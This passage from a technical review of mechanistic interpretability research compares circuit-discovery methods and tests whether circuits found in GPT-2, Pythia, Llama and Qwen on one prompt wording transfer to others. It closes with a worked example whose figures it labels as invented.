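Variengien and Winsor checked for this problem by comparing each patched run with an ordinary prompt that should produce the same answer. They joined the base's story to the source's question and ran Pythia-2.8b on the result. After request-patching, the important heads attended to the correct token 7% less than in the ordinary run, on average, and contributed 11% less to the answer. The MLPs contributed 5% more. Agreement on individual components was weaker, with the sets of top contributors overlapping by 57%, compared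 with 73–83% for repeated measurements on identical prompts.

Patching only part of the state worked much worse. When Variengien and Winsor forced every head's attention to the story to match the ordinary prompt but left the base's question in place, the requested name averaged a probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request-patching. They speculate that late MLPs may have suppressed an answer that did not fit the original question.

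### Controls for index and order

Researchers can find out why a patch fails by varying the moved token's value, index and order separately. The base here is the earlier sentence "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", where "Mary" is at position 5 and is the second name. Each row of the table gives a source prompt whose indirect object can be patched into that position. The rest of each sentence stays the same, with the other name repeated as the giver.

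| Source prompt begins | Vector copied from | Index | Order among names | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the lunch, John and Mary | Mary | 7 | Second | Mary |
| Then, Alice and Tom | Tom | 5 | Second | Tom |
| After the lunch, Alice and Tom | Tom | 7 | Second | Tom |
| After the lunch, Tom and Alice | Tom | 5 | First | Tom |

The source with "John and Mary" leaves the variable unchanged, so any drop in the logit difference measures the harm from the move and the new opening words. If "Then, Alice and Tom" works but "After the lunch, Alice and Tom" fails, the cause is probably the old index or the opening. If only "After the lunch, Tom and Alice" fails, the vector probably encodes the order of the names, since its index matches the base's. If "Then, Alice and Tom" also fails, the move cannot be the cause, because that vector keeps its index and its place in the name order.

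A longer opening changes both the index and the words the model has read. Comparing two openings of equal length would show how much the words matter. In a model with rotary embeddings, a researcher can avoid the problem by changing only the rotation, as Feng and Steinhardt did.

Wessel's experiment lacks a control prompt with one example preceded by 54 tokens of unrelated text, which would give its final token the same index as in a prompt with ten examples. If patching from ten examples raised accuracy more in this padded prompt than in the unpadded one, after allowing for any effect of the padding itself, the difference would estimate how much moving the activation 54 positions reduces the accuracy gain.

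## Circuits found on differently worded prompts

When researchers average edge scores over every sentence that fits a schema, they assume that the model processes all those sentences with the same circuit. If GPT-2 small used one set of heads for sentences beginning "Then," and another for sentences beginning "While", the average would mix the two circuits, even if every token span were matched correctly.

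Three studies test this assumption by comparing circuits found on different versions of a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compare circuits for single prompts from different templates. Rai and colleagues check whether a circuit found on one version of a task still works on another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces a graph for each prompt and groups the graphs. All three find that circuits depend on the prompt, but how much they do varies widely between models and tasks.

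### Overlap and transfer

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. For two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, it is

$$J = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

or the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit has four edges and they share two, J is 2/6, or 0.33.

A value of J means little without reference points. Two random circuits that each contain a share p of the model's edges have an expected J of about p/(2 − p), which is 0.026 when p is 5%. Rai and colleagues provide an upper reference point. They split the prompts for one version of a task into halves, found a circuit on each, and measured a J of only 0.58 between the two circuits, so J can be well below 1 without any change in wording.

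A transfer test measures whether a circuit works on other prompts, regardless of which edges it contains. Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit found on variant i when tested on prompts from variant j. Rai and colleagues compare it with the circuit found on variant j itself:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

The transfer fails if this shortfall is larger than chance variation would explain. That variation is estimated by resampling the 200 test prompts twice, recording the difference between the two faithfulness scores, and repeating this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of these differences. Across variants, it ranges from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with a median of 5.6.

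Suppose the circuits in the small example have these scores and the noise floor is 0.10.

| Circuit found on | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Wording B | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Transfer between two circuits can succeed in one direction and fail in the other, even though their overlap is the same in both. Circuit A fails to transfer to B's prompts, where it falls 0.30 short, but circuit B transfers to A's prompts, where it falls only 0.05 short.

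### What the comparisons leave out

None of the three studies compares circuits position by position.

| Study | Token positions | Prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Edges have no position | Same template with one or two words swapped; no reported check of token counts |
| Rai and colleagues | Edges have no position | Equal token length within each pair |
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | Each graph records token pairs, but the comparison drops them | None needed |

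Dropping positions lets researchers compare prompts of any length without a schema. It also means that a head doing the same job at token 11 in one sentence and token 13 in another counts as a match. If two circuits still differ, misaligned tokens are not the direct cause, and a schema could not make them agree. (Some of the difference could come from scores that cancel when the search sums over positions.)

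Agreement between circuits is harder to interpret, because these comparisons would count an edge as shared even if it mattered at S2 in one sentence and at END in the other. The studies can therefore show that a group of prompts should not share a schema circuit, but not that a particular schema is right.

### Two groups of templates for verb agreement

Wu and colleagues study subject-verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" takes a singular verb and "The books on the table" a plural one. They score edges with CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient between the two inputs by the total change in an activation, while CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step.

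Suppose an activation rises by 1 in the first step, when its gradient is 2, and by 3 in the second, when its gradient is 0. CEAP multiplies the change by the gradient within each step and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 1 by the total change of 4, which gives 4, although the activation had no effect during most of its rise. When Wu and colleagues redrew the prompts from a single template, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's. This makes it less likely that the differences between circuits found on different templates are only sampling noise.

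For the main comparison, they took 1,000 prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which faithfulness was, on average, within 0.2 of its ideal value of 1, then calculated J for every pair of circuits. In GPT-2 small, the verb-agreement templates formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Wu and colleagues also report that circuits depend on the template for indirect objects and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. (For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, even 6,000 edges per circuit did not bring faithfulness within 0.2 of 1.)

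A split like this could arise because the templates require different amounts of information to move between positions, even though the same grammatical rule applies to both. In "The teachers the parent", the next verb must agree with "parent", the last token. The source prompt changes only that token, so edges that carry information from earlier positions score 0. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model has to carry the number of "senators" forward to "and". The templates would also be awkward to combine in a schema, because the noun that determines the verb form and the final token need separate spans in the longer prompt but are the same token in the shorter one.

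Wu and colleagues use these two prompts to show how badly a circuit can transfer. The score is the probability of verb forms that fit the base prompt minus the probability of forms that don't.

| Base prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

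The two circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of them, a Jaccard similarity of 0.126. The circuit found on "The teachers the parent" works fairly well on the longer prompt. When the longer prompt's circuit is used on "The teachers the parent", the model favours plural verbs after "parent".

Wu and colleagues describe this as pushing the output in the opposite direction from the one intended, but the circuit may have had no effect. During the test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the source prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for a plural verb, so a circuit that did nothing would also give a negative score. The published table omits the score on the source prompt, so it does not show whether the borrowed circuit reversed the effect or failed to produce it. Either result would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to control the model's behaviour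 through that circuit.

Wu and colleagues argue from results like these that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. An unlimited number of templates could still share a limited number of circuits. The verb-agreement templates fell into only two clear groups, and a new template might belong to one of them. But as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can yet predict which group a new template will join.

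They also tested whether training a model with mostly zero weights makes it reuse one circuit for many templates, and found no clear evidence that it does. On a coding task that requires closing a quotation with the right mark, circuits from different templates had an average J of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar test loss. On a task about "else" and "elif", the average was 0.39 in both models. These values are far above the roughly 0.03 expected by chance for circuits of that size, so templates can have different circuits and still share many edges.

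### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. In entity binding, the prompt states which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. For example, if a prompt puts a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, the model should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". Within a task, the variants differ in complexity (such as the number of boxes), syntax or vocabulary.

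Each variant's circuit consists of the top 5% of edges as ranked by EAP-IG on 600 prompts. The transfer tests covered 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model could not do.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
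| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures occurred on prompts that list eight objects in eight boxes and ask about one of them. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth object's own circuit reached 0.93. The paper's main text presents this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but its full results give the first object's circuit 0.80 on its own prompts. Circuit overlap also fell with distance, from 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring list positions to 0.41 for the first and eighth. Even prompts with the same template can therefore depend on different edges.

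Rai and colleagues suggest that a one-way transfer means either that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. It could also mean that one of the two searches produced a poor circuit. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three boxes reached only 0.41 on its own prompts. The circuits for the six other list lengths all did better on those prompts, and the three-box circuit fell well short on all of theirs. This one weak circuit therefore accounts for six one-way pairs. The noise floor does not rule out such cases because it accounts for the choice of test prompts but not the choice of search prompts.

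The test also counts overshooting as a successful transfer. For example, the circuit for eight boxes passed with a score of 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, nearly twice the effect in the full model.

Rai and colleagues treat the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their best evidence for different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, compare prompts that use names with prompts that use labels such as "Person X". Another compares indirect-object prompts that have three names with prompts that have an extra sentence. The last three involve the position of the queried object. Some pairs are more convincing than others. In GPT-2 small, the shortfalls between names and labels were 27.0 and 12.7 points, against a noise floor of 4.0. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth object scored 0.96 on questions about the third. It failed only because the third object's own circuit scored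 1.08, even though the eighth object's circuit was closer to the full model.

Few of the 136 pairs test wording alone; 98 are entity-binding pairs that change the number of boxes or the queried position. The addition task comes closest to plain rewording, with prompts such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" and "How much is 20 plus 40?" In Llama, every circuit for one phrasing came within 0.03 of the native circuit on the others. The two one-way results for addition reflect very small noise floors rather than a practical failure. J was only 0.51–0.56 between these phrasings, so two circuits can be nearly interchangeable even when many of their edges differ.

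### Pooling the two orders of names

Rai and colleagues' results are also relevant to Haklay and colleagues' decision to write separate schemas for ABBA prompts (indirect object first) and BABA prompts (subject first). The table shows the faithfulness of circuits found in GPT-2 small with EAP-IG and with direct patching of each edge.

| Circuit found on | EAP-IG, tested on ABBA | EAP-IG, tested on BABA | Direct patching, tested on ABBA | Direct patching, tested on BABA |
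|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both orders mixed | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

In GPT-2 small, with both methods, the BABA circuit worked on ABBA prompts but the ABBA circuit did poorly on BABA prompts. A circuit found on a mix of the two orders did worse on ABBA prompts than either separate circuit. Keeping the orders apart therefore seems sensible in this model, even aside from the rule that spans must come in the same order. The case is weaker in Qwen, where the ABBA and BABA circuits came within 0.04 of each other on both sets of prompts.

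### One faithful circuit for two tasks

Mixing prompts can also hide the problem by producing a circuit that works well on all of them. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama by finding circuits on addition alone, on entity binding alone, and on an equal mixture of the two, keeping 5% of edges each time.

| Circuit found on | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
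| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit was useless on entity-binding prompts and the entity-binding circuit was useless on addition prompts, but searching on a mixture of the two gave one circuit that did well on both. It did so because the search had mostly joined the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both of those circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

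This can happen because averaging lowers an edge's score without reducing it to zero. An edge that scores 6 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 3 over an even mixture, which is still higher than an edge that scores 2 on both. The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, a circuit found on a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts matched the dedicated indirect-object circuit once indirect-object prompts made up 40% of the mixture.

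Rai and colleagues found the effect in all ten combinations of task and model that they tested with EAP-IG, and in one test with direct patching. With plain EAP, it was absent in two of nine combinations. In one of those two, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding.

A circuit can have high faithfulness on a pooled dataset even if the prompts don't share a mechanism. The schema circuits of Haklay and colleagues, whose prompts come from several templates, could therefore combine different mechanisms. Testing each circuit separately on each template would reveal any template on which it has low faithfulness, but not whether it combines two mechanisms. To check for this, a researcher has to find circuits on each template separately and test whether they transfer to the others.

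### Sorting prompts before the search

This remedy assumes that the researcher knows how to divide the data. Rai and colleagues propose letting the edge scores suggest the groups, a procedure they call data-driven circuit discovery:

1. Score every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Compress each prompt's list of marks to 20 numbers, then use a standard clustering method, k-means, to group prompts with similar lists.
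4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

When Rai and colleagues applied the procedure to a mix of prompts from two to four tasks, depending on the model, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. In GPT-2 small, for example, four of the seven clusters held indirect-object prompts and three held sequence-completion prompts.

Separating variants of one task was harder. The rule for choosing the number of clusters usually returned about ten when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues supplied the correct number. With that number, the clusters separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in both directions. For indirect objects, every prompt fell into a cluster dominated by one variant. For entity binding, 87–99% of prompts did, compared with 50% for random groups.

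They then checked whether each cluster's circuit was faithful mainly to its own variant. This was clear in four of the seven pairs and weakly true in a fifth, but random groups of the same size gave a similar pattern in two. For the pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

A clean split between clusters also doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ. In Llama, the clusters perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, even though the circuits for these variants were interchangeable, with the same scores to two decimal places. Rai and colleagues treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right.

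Clustering works without a schema here because each edge is the same item in every prompt. If edges also had token positions, a researcher would have to match them across prompts before comparing scores. This would be circular, because the clusters are supposed to show which prompts can share a schema. The researcher could instead cluster on edges without positions, then write a schema for each group and search again with PEAP. They would still need to divide any group whose prompts put the spans in different orders.

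### Tracing a circuit from one prompt

The methods described so far need a source prompt for each base prompt. ACC++, the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, needs only one run of the model on one prompt. It starts with the components that directly raise the logit of the correct answer and works backwards, identifying which earlier outputs made each attention head attend where it did.

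A head's match between the attending token d and the attended token s, before the softmax, is

$$A'_{ds} = x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s$$

where $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the residual vectors at the two tokens and Ω combines the head's query and key matrices. ACC++ breaks this number into parts in two ways. The vector $x_d$ is a sum of outputs $o_c$ from earlier components, and Ω is a sum of paired directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$. Together these give

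$$A'_{ds} = \sum_c \sum_k (o_c \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_s)$$

so each part belongs to one component writing along one direction. The method ranks the parts by their effect on the final attention weight and removes them in order until the weight falls below a threshold. The parts it had to remove become edges. It repeats the procedure for $x_s$, then moves on to the heads that wrote those parts.

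For the indirect-object prompts, the threshold is 2.5 divided by the number of tokens the head can attend to, so with ten tokens it is 0.25. Suppose nine of them have a match of 0 and the tenth has a match of 5, which is the sum of three parts: 3, 1.5 and 0.5. The tenth token's attention weight is then 0.94. Removing the largest part lowers it to 0.45, and removing the next lowers it to 0.15, below the threshold, so the trace gains two edges. These removals are calculated from stored values, without running the model again.

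Avoiding source prompts removes the problem of matching tokens within a pair, but it changes what the circuit means. An ACC++ edge helps explain why a head attended to a token, whereas an EAP edge estimates how the output would change if one component's contribution came from another prompt. ACC++ also stops at MLPs without tracing what caused their outputs, and the size of its graphs depends on the threshold. But removing selected signals often changed performance on indirect objects, so the edges are not only descriptions of attention.

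### Groups by name order and by wording

To compare graphs from different prompts, the researchers turn each graph into a list of ones and zeros. An entry can stand for a node, an edge, or an edge with the direction it uses. The distance between two graphs is 1 − J. Clustering starts with each graph in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average distance between them. The graph with the smallest average distance to the others in its group represents that group.

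The dataset had 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. The researchers used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The groups were clearest when the comparison included directions.

- **GPT-2 small** split into ABBA and BABA, with no clear grouping by wording inside either one.
- **Pythia-160M** formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
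- **Gemma-2 2B** showed some tendency to separate the orders, but its groups did not follow either division cleanly.

For GPT-2 small, this agrees with the clusters that Rai and colleagues found, which also divided roughly by name order. It suggests that one schema can reasonably cover many wordings with the same name order in that model. Using one schema this way would be riskier in Pythia-160M, where each wording might need its own check.

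The representatives for GPT-2 small show how circuits can contain the same heads but differ in ways that a comparison of heads alone would miss. Head (9, 9), or head 9 in layer 9, copies the indirect object to the output in both orders, but the signals that determine where it attends point in partly opposite directions in the two representatives. In the BABA prompt, four earlier heads mark the indirect object with a signal that a language model labelled as the second item in a pair. That signal would pick out the wrong name in an ABBA prompt, where head (9, 9) relies on more general cues about sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, but the difference in direction does not depend on them.

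The same thing happens across languages. In mGPT, a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used mostly the same heads and MLPs. When the comparison included directions, the graphs grouped first by template structure and then by language, and Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the others. A circuit defined by components could therefore look the same in all four languages while the information passing through it differed.

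In Pythia-160M, the split by wording may be less fundamental than it looks. Most heads received very similar signals in the representatives for two wordings, one in which the people "were working at the store" and one in which they "were commuting to the station". One difference came from the word "to", which occurs twice in the second sentence. Head (4, 5) links the repeated name to its first mention in both sentences, but in the second it also acts on the repeated "to". This apparently helps the model distinguish the "to" that introduces the recipient from the one that introduces the station.

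A list of heads would include head (4, 5) for both sentences. A schema circuit could separate what the head does with the name from what it does with "to", because S2 and the final token have their own spans. However, the first "to" would be in the span for the opening action, along with "commuting" and "the station", and sentences without a second "to" would lower the edge's average score.

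## When different circuits perform the same computation

Circuits found on two phrasings can share few edges even if the model handles both phrasings in the same way. A language model often has several routes that carry the same information, and a search for a small circuit can leave some of them out. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues found that circuits failed to transfer between many pairs of prompt variants. This is stronger evidence, but transfer also depends on the size of the circuits and on how researchers test them.

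### How a search picks one of several routes

ACDC considers edges one at a time and removes an edge if the output stays within a fixed threshold of the full model's. Suppose edges A and B carry the same signal, either one is enough, and the threshold is 0.0010. On one set of prompts, removing A changes the output by 0.0009, so ACDC removes it. Only B now carries the signal, so removing it would change the output a lot, and ACDC keeps it. On another set, removing A changes the output by 0.0011, so ACDC keeps A. Removing B then changes the output by 0.0008, so ACDC removes B. The two circuits keep different edges but produce almost the same output.

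*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks for this effect in five Pythia models. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The correct continuation is the target word. The researchers sorted words by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and drew each prompt's words from one of four frequency bands, or from a mix of bands in a control condition. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition and model, which gave 75 circuits.

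Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index. The last column is the accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions, divided by the full circuit's accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy of common edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
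| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, since the difference between the two kinds of overlap is statistically reliable in every model. But that difference is at most 0.032, and even repeated searches within one band differ in many of the edges they keep. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges found for a band appeared in all three of its circuits. Those circuits still worked about equally well on one another's prompts.

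The edges that vary also tend to be marginal, as in the example of A and B. EAP-IG ranked 59–84% of the edges found in only one condition too low to enter a circuit of the same size, compared with 20–32% of the edges found in all five conditions.

### Shared edges, transfer and a positive control

The edges common to all five conditions are not enough by themselves, especially in the largest model. However, edges found in at least three of the five conditions close at least 99% of the gap between this common core and the full circuit in the four models above 70 million parameters. Edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. (Three conditions out of five is not a strict test of sharing, because the control prompts contain words from every band. An edge that only two bands need could also enter the control circuit and so reach three.)

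In another test, the researchers added the rest of each band's circuit to the common core. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the band's own prompts and by 0.733 on prompts from other bands. The paper calls the added edges band-specific, which it defines as found in only one condition. But the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, so the added edges probably include many that other bands share. That would make it less surprising that they help on every band.

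Whole circuits transferred more unevenly. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92.1% accuracy on higher-frequency prompts. Circuits from the two higher-frequency bands reached only 71.7% on lower-frequency prompts, where the lower-frequency circuits scored 80–86%. The researchers attribute this asymmetry to circuit size, because ACDC kept more edges for rare words, with an average of 2,567 in the lowest band and 2,024 in the highest. That is plausible, but confirming it would require testing circuits of equal size.

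They also patched the whole residual vector at the final token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. At the best layer, the four larger models gave the source prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the success rates of patches between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The best layers were late, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the vector may already contain the answer. This is good evidence that the model represents its answer the same way for rare and common words, but weaker evidence that it computes the answer the same way.

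To check that the method can detect different mechanisms when they exist, the researchers trained small transformers as a positive control. In the training task, the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating attention heads broke only the copying rule, and ablating MLPs broke only the memorised one. The average overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. This was an easy case because the two rules relied on different kinds of component. A mechanism that uses the same heads at different tokens would be harder to detect.

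The researchers repeated the main comparison on subject-verb agreement, again varying word frequency within a fixed sentence frame. Circuits from one frequency band transferred well to others. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits did reliably better on their own band, by 1.9 percentage points.

### Shorter prompts and token positions

These experiments varied word frequency, not syntax. One small additional test varied length by removing the ten middle words from the copying prompts for Pythia-160M, which shortened them from 21 tokens to 11. The overlap between the two circuits was 0.539.

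| Circuit found on | Accuracy on 11-token prompts | Accuracy on 21-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 11-token prompts | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| 21-token prompts | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The paper reports a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, which matches the average of 80.4/82.7 and 88.9/92.4. Each ratio compares a circuit's scores on two sets of prompts. Rai and colleagues instead compare a borrowed circuit with the one found on the test prompts, and by that measure the two directions of transfer differ. The long-prompt circuit scores 6.2 points higher than the short-prompt circuit on short prompts, but the short-prompt circuit scores 12.0 points lower than the long-prompt circuit on long prompts. Size does not explain this shortfall, because the short-prompt circuit has slightly more edges (1,498, compared with 1,392). A single poor search could explain it, since the comparison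 uses only one circuit for each length.

None of these transfer tests separates token positions. The circuits keep each edge at every token, so transfer can look better than it would with position-aware circuits. The researchers compared how EAP-IG scores were distributed over the five repeated words. For edges that two circuits shared, the distributions were nearly identical, though slightly less similar between bands than within them. A large difference in position is therefore unlikely for the copying task, but this comparison did not test transfer, and each role stayed in the same position across those prompts.

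### Keeping selected edges or whole components

A circuit's score also depends on what the test counts as part of the circuit. Suppose a head connects to 50 later components, and the search selected three of those connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps those three and ablates the other 47. Source-level evaluation keeps all 50, because the head is the source of at least one selected edge.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measures the difference on the edges common to all five conditions. Source-level evaluation raised accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B, from about 12% to about 97%, so an incomplete set of edges looked like a nearly perfect circuit. Two different circuits could also look interchangeable at source level just because they contain the same heads.

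The researchers recommend treating source-level scores as an upper bound. That fits the copying task, but earlier work by Miller and colleagues shows that it does not fit every circuit. The indirect-object circuit originally scored 87% on a test that kept each selected head's full output at its assigned roles. When Miller and colleagues kept only the circuit's edges at those roles, the median score rose to well over 100%. They found this worrying because the edge-level test represents the original hypothesis most closely. Keeping more connections does not always raise the score, because a connection outside the circuit can carry a signal that lowers it.

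The choice of token positions has no consistent effect either. Testing components only at their assigned tokens raised scores for indirect objects but lowered them for the docstring circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak had assigned the docstring circuit's components to particular tokens but tested them at every position. When Miller and colleagues restricted the components to the assigned tokens, the scores were low, which suggests that these components also matter at other positions. No fixed correction can therefore convert scores from one kind of test into scores from another.

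### An agreement circuit moved between templates

Testing one circuit on many sentence structures is more direct evidence about phrasing. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, did this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B. Their circuit has 18 neurons, which are single units inside the MLPs, and one attention head:

- Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns.
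- Head 7 in layer 13 carries the subject's number to the final token.
- Eight neurons at the final token promote or oppose particular verb forms.

The circuit needs only two roles, the subject and the final token, so it can apply to sentences of any length.

They found it on sentences such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is". In the source prompt, "key" becomes "keys" and the verb should be "are". Let G be the log-probability of the base's verb form minus that of the source's. Sufficiency measures how far copying the circuit's activations moves G towards its value on the source prompt:

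$$\text{Suff} = \frac{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{patched}}}{G_{\text{base}} - G_{\text{source}}}$$

On average, G was 3.48 on the base, −3.48 on the source and −2.29 after the patch. The patch therefore moved G (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%, of the way from its base value to its source value. Replacing the circuit's activations with averages lowered G from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 78%.

The circuit worked about as well when both prompts came from another template. Sufficiency was 89% for sentences with one kind of relative clause, 80% for those with another, and 78% for simple sentences with nothing between subject and verb. It was 82% on 80 prompts based on Wikipedia sentences, including "The island of Hispaniola, shared by Haiti and the Dominican Republic," where many tokens separate the subject from the verb.

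Yao and colleagues then copied activations between templates, always from a subject of the opposite grammatical number. The table shows sufficiency for three of the four source templates.

| Base template | Source: prepositional phrase | Source: subject relative clause | Source: simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 97% | 59% |
| Subject relative clause | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Object relative clause | 72% | 82% | 53% |
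| Simple | 85% | 93% | 78% |

Activations from longer sentences controlled the verb in simple ones, but activations from simple sentences had a weaker effect on longer ones, possibly because the subject of a prompt like "The key" is also the final token. The head doesn't have to move the subject's number from one token to another, so its output may be a poor substitute for its output in a longer sentence. Wu and colleagues' worst transfer failure, in GPT-2 small, also involved a prompt that ended with the noun the verb agrees with.

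Adding an opening phrase or lengthening the phrase between subject and verb left sufficiency at 81–88%, so length alone was not the problem. But adding an adverb after "cabinet", as in "The key to the cabinet often", reduced sufficiency to 42%. The circuit failed on these sentences even though the model still strongly favoured the correct verb form, with a G of 3.70. The patch lowered G to 0.56, but the model still favoured the base's verb form on average.

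Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons at the final token may work only after a noun phrase. The model could then use the same route to carry the subject's number but different neurons to choose the verb after an adverb. They propose testing this by keeping the earlier part of the circuit fixed and searching for new neurons at the final token. The inserted adverb matters because it changes what kind of token fills the final role, and a role map or schema would not show that change.

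These are strong results for a circuit found on one template, but the experiments mainly test transfer from that template to others. Yao and colleagues built the circuit partly by hand and did not search for separate circuits on the other templates, so it is unclear whether those searches would find the same neurons. The circuit is also incomplete, since another head and some neurons at the preposition carry number information too.

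In the same study, different attention heads did similar work at different points in training. After 2,000 steps, Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% of sentence pairs, and head 7 in layer 15 was the main head carrying the subject's grammatical number to the verb. After 143,000 steps, the model was right on 94.8%, and the main head was head 7 in layer 13. A list of components would make these look like different mechanisms, although both heads carry the same information.

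### What a match would require

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines sameness without requiring shared components. Two models have equivalent interpretations if every network that implements one model's algorithm also implements the other's. To estimate this, Sun and Toneva alter parts of a model outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm unchanged, and check whether the altered version resembles the original more than it resembles the other model. A score of 1 means the models are indistinguishable by this comparison. For indirect objects, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. The method compares models, so using it on two phrasings in one model would need further work.

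For now, a researcher who wants to know whether a circuit from varied sentences matches one from a fixed template can combine several tests:

1. **Use circuits of equal size.** If one circuit has 500 edges and the other 1,000, their Jaccard index cannot exceed 0.5, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. Larger circuits may also transfer better just because they keep more. For schema circuits, the relevant size is the number of token-level edges on the same prompts.
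2. **Repeat each search on fresh prompts.** This gives a reference point for overlap. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three searches, and at least five for models with a billion parameters or more.
3. **Test transfer in both directions.** Each borrowed circuit should come close to the circuit found on the test prompts, for every wording and not just on average.
4. **Patch between phrasings.** Activations from corresponding tokens should work almost as well across phrasings as within one, in both directions. The patch should replace the circuit's own activations before the model has settled on an answer. A control for the change of index is also necessary, since position encodings can make a patch fail.
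5. **Evaluate both circuits at the same level.** Both tests should keep either selected edges or whole components, treat token positions in the same way, and use the same kind of ablation.

Suppose a researcher studies indirect objects in GPT-2 small, using only prompts that name the subject first. The researcher finds one circuit using a single 15-token template and another using four wordings of different lengths. Both searches use the nine-span schema described earlier, so either circuit can be expanded to fit any of the prompts. The researcher runs each search three times and chooses circuits with about 600 token-level edges on the fixed template. All the results below are invented.

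| Measure | Fixed-template circuits | Varied-wording circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between repeated searches | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Edge-level faithfulness on the fixed template | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Edge-level faithfulness on the four wordings | 0.83 | 0.86 |

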